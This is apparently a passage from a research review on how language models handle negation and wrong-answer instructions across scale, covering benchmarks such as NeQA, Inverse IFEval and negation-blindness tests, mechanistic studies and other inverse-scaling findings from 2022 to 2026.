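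One result from Zhang's team is harder to reconcile with the KAIST study. They saw no clear inverse scaling in zero-shot GPT-3 when the negation was a prefix such as "un-" or "in-", or when "can" became "cannot". They suspect that replacing a word has a different effect from adding a separate "not". But Jang's team found a clear inverse trend with "incorrect", "inappropriate" and "unnatural", which all have such prefixes. The position of the negated word may matter more than its form, because a prefix in the question changes what the question is about, while a prefix in the instruction changes only what the model should do with an answer to which it already assigns a high probability.

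### Why noticing negation comes later

The split into two skills describes the trend but does not explain why one skill should lag behind the other. Jang and colleagues' conjecture about training text would explain the lag, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to testing it. They added a remark to each of a set of positive and negative sentences, usually "This does suggest it is good" and occasionally "This does not suggest it is good". They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on these texts, varying only the share of negated remarks and the number of passes through the data.

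After one pass, the models showed inverse scaling on negated remarks when these made up 0.01% of the data, U-shaped scaling at 0.1% and positive scaling at 1%. Three passes had a similar effect to a larger share of negated remarks, with scaling becoming U-shaped at 0.01% and positive at 0.1%. On ordinary remarks, larger models always did better.

The researchers suggest that this happens because training reduces the average error over all the text, and negated sentences contribute so little to that average that a model may not learn to handle them until it has learned most of the rest. A larger model, or one trained for longer, reaches that stage sooner. On this view the KAIST conjecture and the distractor account are complementary, because rarity delays the second skill and the delay produces the falling curve. The evidence is limited, since the models were small, the negation always took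 the same form and the training was fine-tuning on artificial text. It shows that rarity *can* produce the whole range of trends, but does not establish that it did so in GPT-3. The experiment also did not include instructions to give a wrong answer, which are probably much rarer in ordinary text than the word "not".

Michaelov and Bergen studied the effect of longer training on models trained on ordinary text. They tested seven models from the open Pythia series, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at eight points during training. On NeQA, accuracy tended to fall with both size and training, but the largest model improved suddenly near the end. Their statistical analysis likewise showed that larger models gained more from additional data. This pattern would be expected if the largest model had begun to respond to negation. But the jump occurred in a single model in an exploratory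 study, and a GPT-3 model of almost the same size had scored well below chance on Zhang's version of the questions.

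## Whether later models reversed the trend, late 2022 to 2026

A search found no rerun of the nine KAIST tasks on newer models. In 2026 Yoon and colleagues built a version of their benchmark that asked for an incorrect option, much like the KAIST prompts, but they dropped it and kept only questions with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The evidence therefore comes from related tests. In most of these, larger models do better than smaller ones, but models that answer without reasoning first still fail often.

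The tests cover three abilities, and a model may have one without the others. The KAIST prompts required a model to give a wrong answer on request. Other tests check whether a model understands "not" in a statement or question, or whether it obeys a prohibition such as "do not add comments".

### A larger base model

The first evidence came within two months of the KAIST preprint. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize on PaLM, a Google base model with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest PaLM took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Of the eleven winning tasks, six showed U-shaped scaling, four inverse scaling and one positive scaling. The six included two that resemble the KAIST prompts, NeQA and the task of ending a famous quotation with the wrong word.

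The first version of the paper covered only the four first-round winners and reported U-shaped scaling on three. Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organizers, objected that the Google team had changed some of the tasks. Some prompts included a worked example where the contest had given none. Another included fewer examples than the contest's version, which mattered because misleading patterns in the examples had caused the inverse scaling on that task. When the team switched to the contest's exact prompts, the number of tasks with U-shaped scaling fell from three to two. Perez accepted the corrected result and still found it somewhat surprising, given how consistently other series of models had got worse. The later version, which covers all eleven tasks, also uses the contest's prompts.

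The largest model on a U-shaped curve can still do poorly. On NeQA, even the best PaLM model scored close to chance, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest one trailed the smallest. Their paper includes GPT-4 results for five other tasks but not for NeQA.

The smallest and largest PaLM models probably scored near 50% for different reasons. The smallest had learned few of the answers and had to guess. The largest had presumably learned most of them, so it must have switched to the option that was wrong for the original question on roughly half of the negated ones. If it got 90% of the original questions right (an invented figure) and 50% of the negated ones, its average score would be 70%, compared with 50% for a model that ignores negation. That improvement wouldn't necessarily show that it understood negation, since a model that detects every "not" and then picks at random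 would also average 70%.

When Wei's team added one worked example with reasoning steps, accuracy on NeQA rose steadily with model size. But the example shows the model how to reverse its answer, as in Zhang's similar result for GPT-3.

### Size or training

PaLM is a base model, so its recovery on NeQA can't be due to instruction tuning. *Language models are not naysayers* nevertheless concludes that instruction tuning matters much more than size for reasoning about negation. The study's two kinds of test produced different results.

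In one test, models completed 3,360 negated facts such as "An expectorant isn't a type of". The researchers measured how often a model's top suggestions came from a list of wrong completions, giving more weight to confident suggestions. This error rate rose with model size in the GPT-Neo series, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. It reached 0.17 for a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and was higher still, at 0.20, for text-davinci-003, a later version with more instruction training.

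The other test asked whether one sentence follows from another when negation affects the answer. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was mostly no better at this than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. Text-davinci-003 beat this GPT-3 model on four of the five datasets, in one case by 64% to 27%. The paper says that FLAN-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned Google model about one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, also outperformed GPT-3 on most of the datasets, but its table shows this for only two of the five. Even on those two, FLAN-T5's prompt mentioned that the question involved negation, while GPT-3's did not.

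The "base" GPT-3 in this comparison was text-davinci-001, which had already had some instruction training. The results therefore suggest that better instruction training helped, not that any such training would. That fits InstructGPT's failure in the KAIST study, which predates text-davinci-003. OpenAI did not disclose the newer model's training data, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have included similar exercises.

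### Wrong answers on request

The closest later test to the KAIST prompts is in *Inverse IFEval* (Qinyan Zhang, Xinping Lei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of instructions that conflict with what models usually learn in training. One of its eight categories, "Deliberately Incorrect Answers", has 93 items in English and 93 in Chinese. Each item lists easy questions and specifies how many the model must get right and how many it must get wrong. One example has ten questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and the model must answer exactly five correctly.

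Like the KAIST average score, this test gives no credit for always answering correctly or always answering incorrectly. But it is harder, because the model must also keep count and write its own answers instead of choosing between options.

The table shows the English results for some of the models. The "reasoning" models are trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. The last column gives scores for another category, writing code without comments.

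| Model | Reasoning | Wrong answers on request | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 14% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | No | 22% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 57% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Yes | 58% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 33% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Yes | 75% | 84% |
| Claude 4 Opus Thinking | Yes | 90% | 80% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 94% | 86% |

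Reasoning raised scores far more than size did. Among the Qwen3 models, an eightfold increase in parameters added 8 points without reasoning and 1 point with it, while reasoning added 36 to 43 points at a fixed size. The pattern was stronger in the Chinese results, where the larger Qwen3 model scored 20% without reasoning and 95% with it.

With 93 items, the gap between the two Qwen3 sizes could be chance, but it shows no sign of the 2022 trend, in which larger models did worse. Models without reasoning still score low. GPT-4.1 can certainly answer such questions, but it followed the instruction less than a third of the time. Jang, Ye and Seo had observed the same mismatch in GPT-3.

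Reasoning doesn't guarantee success either. GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, scored 33% in English and only 14% in Chinese. Some of the low scores may reflect training that discourages false statements rather than an inability to give wrong answers, but the benchmark can't distinguish the two.

### "Not" in a question

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, gave models a passage and asked a question about it and the negated version, such as who set fire to his guitar at a 1967 festival and who did *not*. They call it "negation blindness" when a model answers the first question correctly and then gives the same answer to the second. Their questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting documents.

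In all three model families they tested, larger models showed negation blindness less often. In a multiple-choice version, the share of questions affected fell by 37 percentage points between the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The next table gives their results for the other two families when models wrote their own answers. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, show the average score used in the KAIST study and the share of correctly answered original questions on which the model repeated its answer under negation.

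| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Average score | Correct answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 65% | 66% | 65% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 87% | 55% | 71% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 89% | 56% | 72% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 50% | 69% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 85% | 54% | 70% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 92% | 60% | 76% | 42% |

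Accuracy on negated questions fell by 11 points from the 1B Llama model to the 3B, the two smallest, which on its own would look like inverse scaling. But the 3B model repeated a smaller share of its correct answers when the question was negated. Its accuracy fell because it had many more correct answers to repeat. The average score, which stayed flat in 2022, rises with size in both model families.

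The scores are less impressive than the trend. In the four-option multiple-choice version, guessing would yield 75% on negated questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best of the four main models on these questions, scored 65%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 31%. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when it named something popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. This fits the earlier explanation that a "not" may have too little effect to overturn a very probable answer.

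Reasoning helped here too. Kim and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 examples of extended reasoning, and its accuracy on negated questions rose from 50% to 81%. In one chain of thought, the model first picks the player who was sent off in a football match, then changes its answer after noting that the question is about who was *not* sent off. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 showed a smaller advantage, scoring 63% compared with 55% for the much older GPT-3.5. Merely prompting a model to reason step by step usually helped, but it made GPT-3.5 worse on yes-or-no questions.

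Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, used statements instead of questions, comparing the probabilities that models gave to "True" and "False" for about 90,000 sentences, around two-thirds of which contain a negation. Accuracy rose with size in four of five model families, though in GPT-2 it barely moved from 50%. In Qwen2.5 it rose from 48% at 0.5 billion parameters to 67% at 14 billion. The exception was IBM's Granite, where accuracy fell from 58% at 2 billion parameters to 50% at 3 billion.

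They suggest that attention to words like "not" predicts accuracy better than model size does. But they had only three models per family, and their measure sums attention across every part of the network, so larger networks can score higher simply by having more parts.

The most recent results come from Yoon and colleagues, who tested models on more than 50,000 pairs of questions in October 2026. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of correct answers that changed when a question was negated rose from 39% at 4 billion parameters to 47% at 12 billion and 63% at 27 billion. Two newer commercial models did no better than the largest Gemma, with 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Yoon and colleagues do not make clear whether these two models reasoned before answering, which could matter a great deal given Kim's results.

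These figures may exaggerate the problem, because "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question. A model might take "not" for a mistake and answer the question the user probably meant. Yoon's team used a model to check that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but told it to ignore whether they sounded natural. The KAIST prompts are less open to this objection, since a user is unlikely to write "incorrect answer" by accident.

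### Why models still repeat the answer

Two studies from 2026 examined the internal workings of models and found that they do process negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), six base models did well on positive prompts but much worse on negated ones. Llama 3.1 scored 96% on positive prompts and 55% on negated ones, and Qwen2.5 scored 92% and 64%. Their average scores were about 75% and 78%, far above the flat 50% of the base models in the KAIST study, although the task was different. According to the paper, some components process negation correctly, but attention in the later layers favours simple shortcuts. Disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy.

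Yoon's team studied how Gemma 3 produces the answer "Madrid" from a prompt about Spain. One attention head, a component that draws information from other words in the prompt, normally directs about 37% of its attention to the words that identify the answer. Under negation, this share fell to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17% when the model repeated the original answer. In the second case, the negation had an effect but was too weak to change the answer, which may also have happened in the KAIST study.

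They also trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to respond more strongly to negation when it was more confident of the original answer, and penalized changes to its behaviour on ordinary questions. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on the dataset used for training, and from 47% to 85% on five others. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same, so the "zero-sum" trade-off from the KAIST fine-tuning experiment is avoidable, at least for questions with "not".

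Unlikelihood training, which an earlier survey had proposed as a remedy for the KAIST problem, did worse in the same experiment. It made the model change nearly every answer, but on the training dataset only 54% of the new answers were of the right type, such as a city when the question asked for a city.

### Prohibitions

A model can obey a prohibition and still fail to answer wrongly on request. In the *Inverse IFEval* results above, GPT-4.1 scored 83% on writing code without comments and 31% on giving deliberately wrong answers, while the larger Qwen3 model without reasoning scored 85% and 22%. Comments are optional, so a model can just leave them out, but to answer wrongly it has to replace the answer it would normally give. Models also have more trouble with prohibitions that go against a stronger tendency. The same Qwen3 model scored 22% on instructions such as giving ten pieces of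 advice without using a list or separate paragraphs.

A model may understand a prohibition and still violate it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that telling a model not to produce something partly suppresses it, which shows that the instruction registered, but the model may produce it anyway. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) finds that compliance also varies with how the same constraint is worded, for example as a direct negation or as a request to avoid or exclude something.

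In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026), Elkins and Chun examined models' judgements about what someone should do. According to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. This is closer to the danger that Jang, Ye and Seo warned about than a wrong answer in a quiz. But a model that endorses an action in a test would not necessarily carry it out, and the figures don't show whether larger models are more prone to the error.

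### Inverse scaling on other tasks

Researchers have continued to find inverse scaling on tasks unrelated to negation. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which small models averaged 66% and large ones 42%. It proposes answer length as the cause, since requiring short answers reversed the ranking. The problems made up between 4% and 11% of each benchmark, and the researchers chose them because large models did worse on them, which partly explains the size of the gap.

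*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a larger model that processes both images and text did worse than a smaller one. With chain of thought, the larger models recovered 44% of the questions they had lost.

Reasoning can also cause errors. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varies how long a model reasons instead of how large it is, and attributes the resulting errors to "overthinking". On simple counting questions made to resemble famous paradoxes, Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o-series models became more accurate. Longer reasoning also made most models worse at predicting students' grades, but adding a few examples to the prompt removed the effect.
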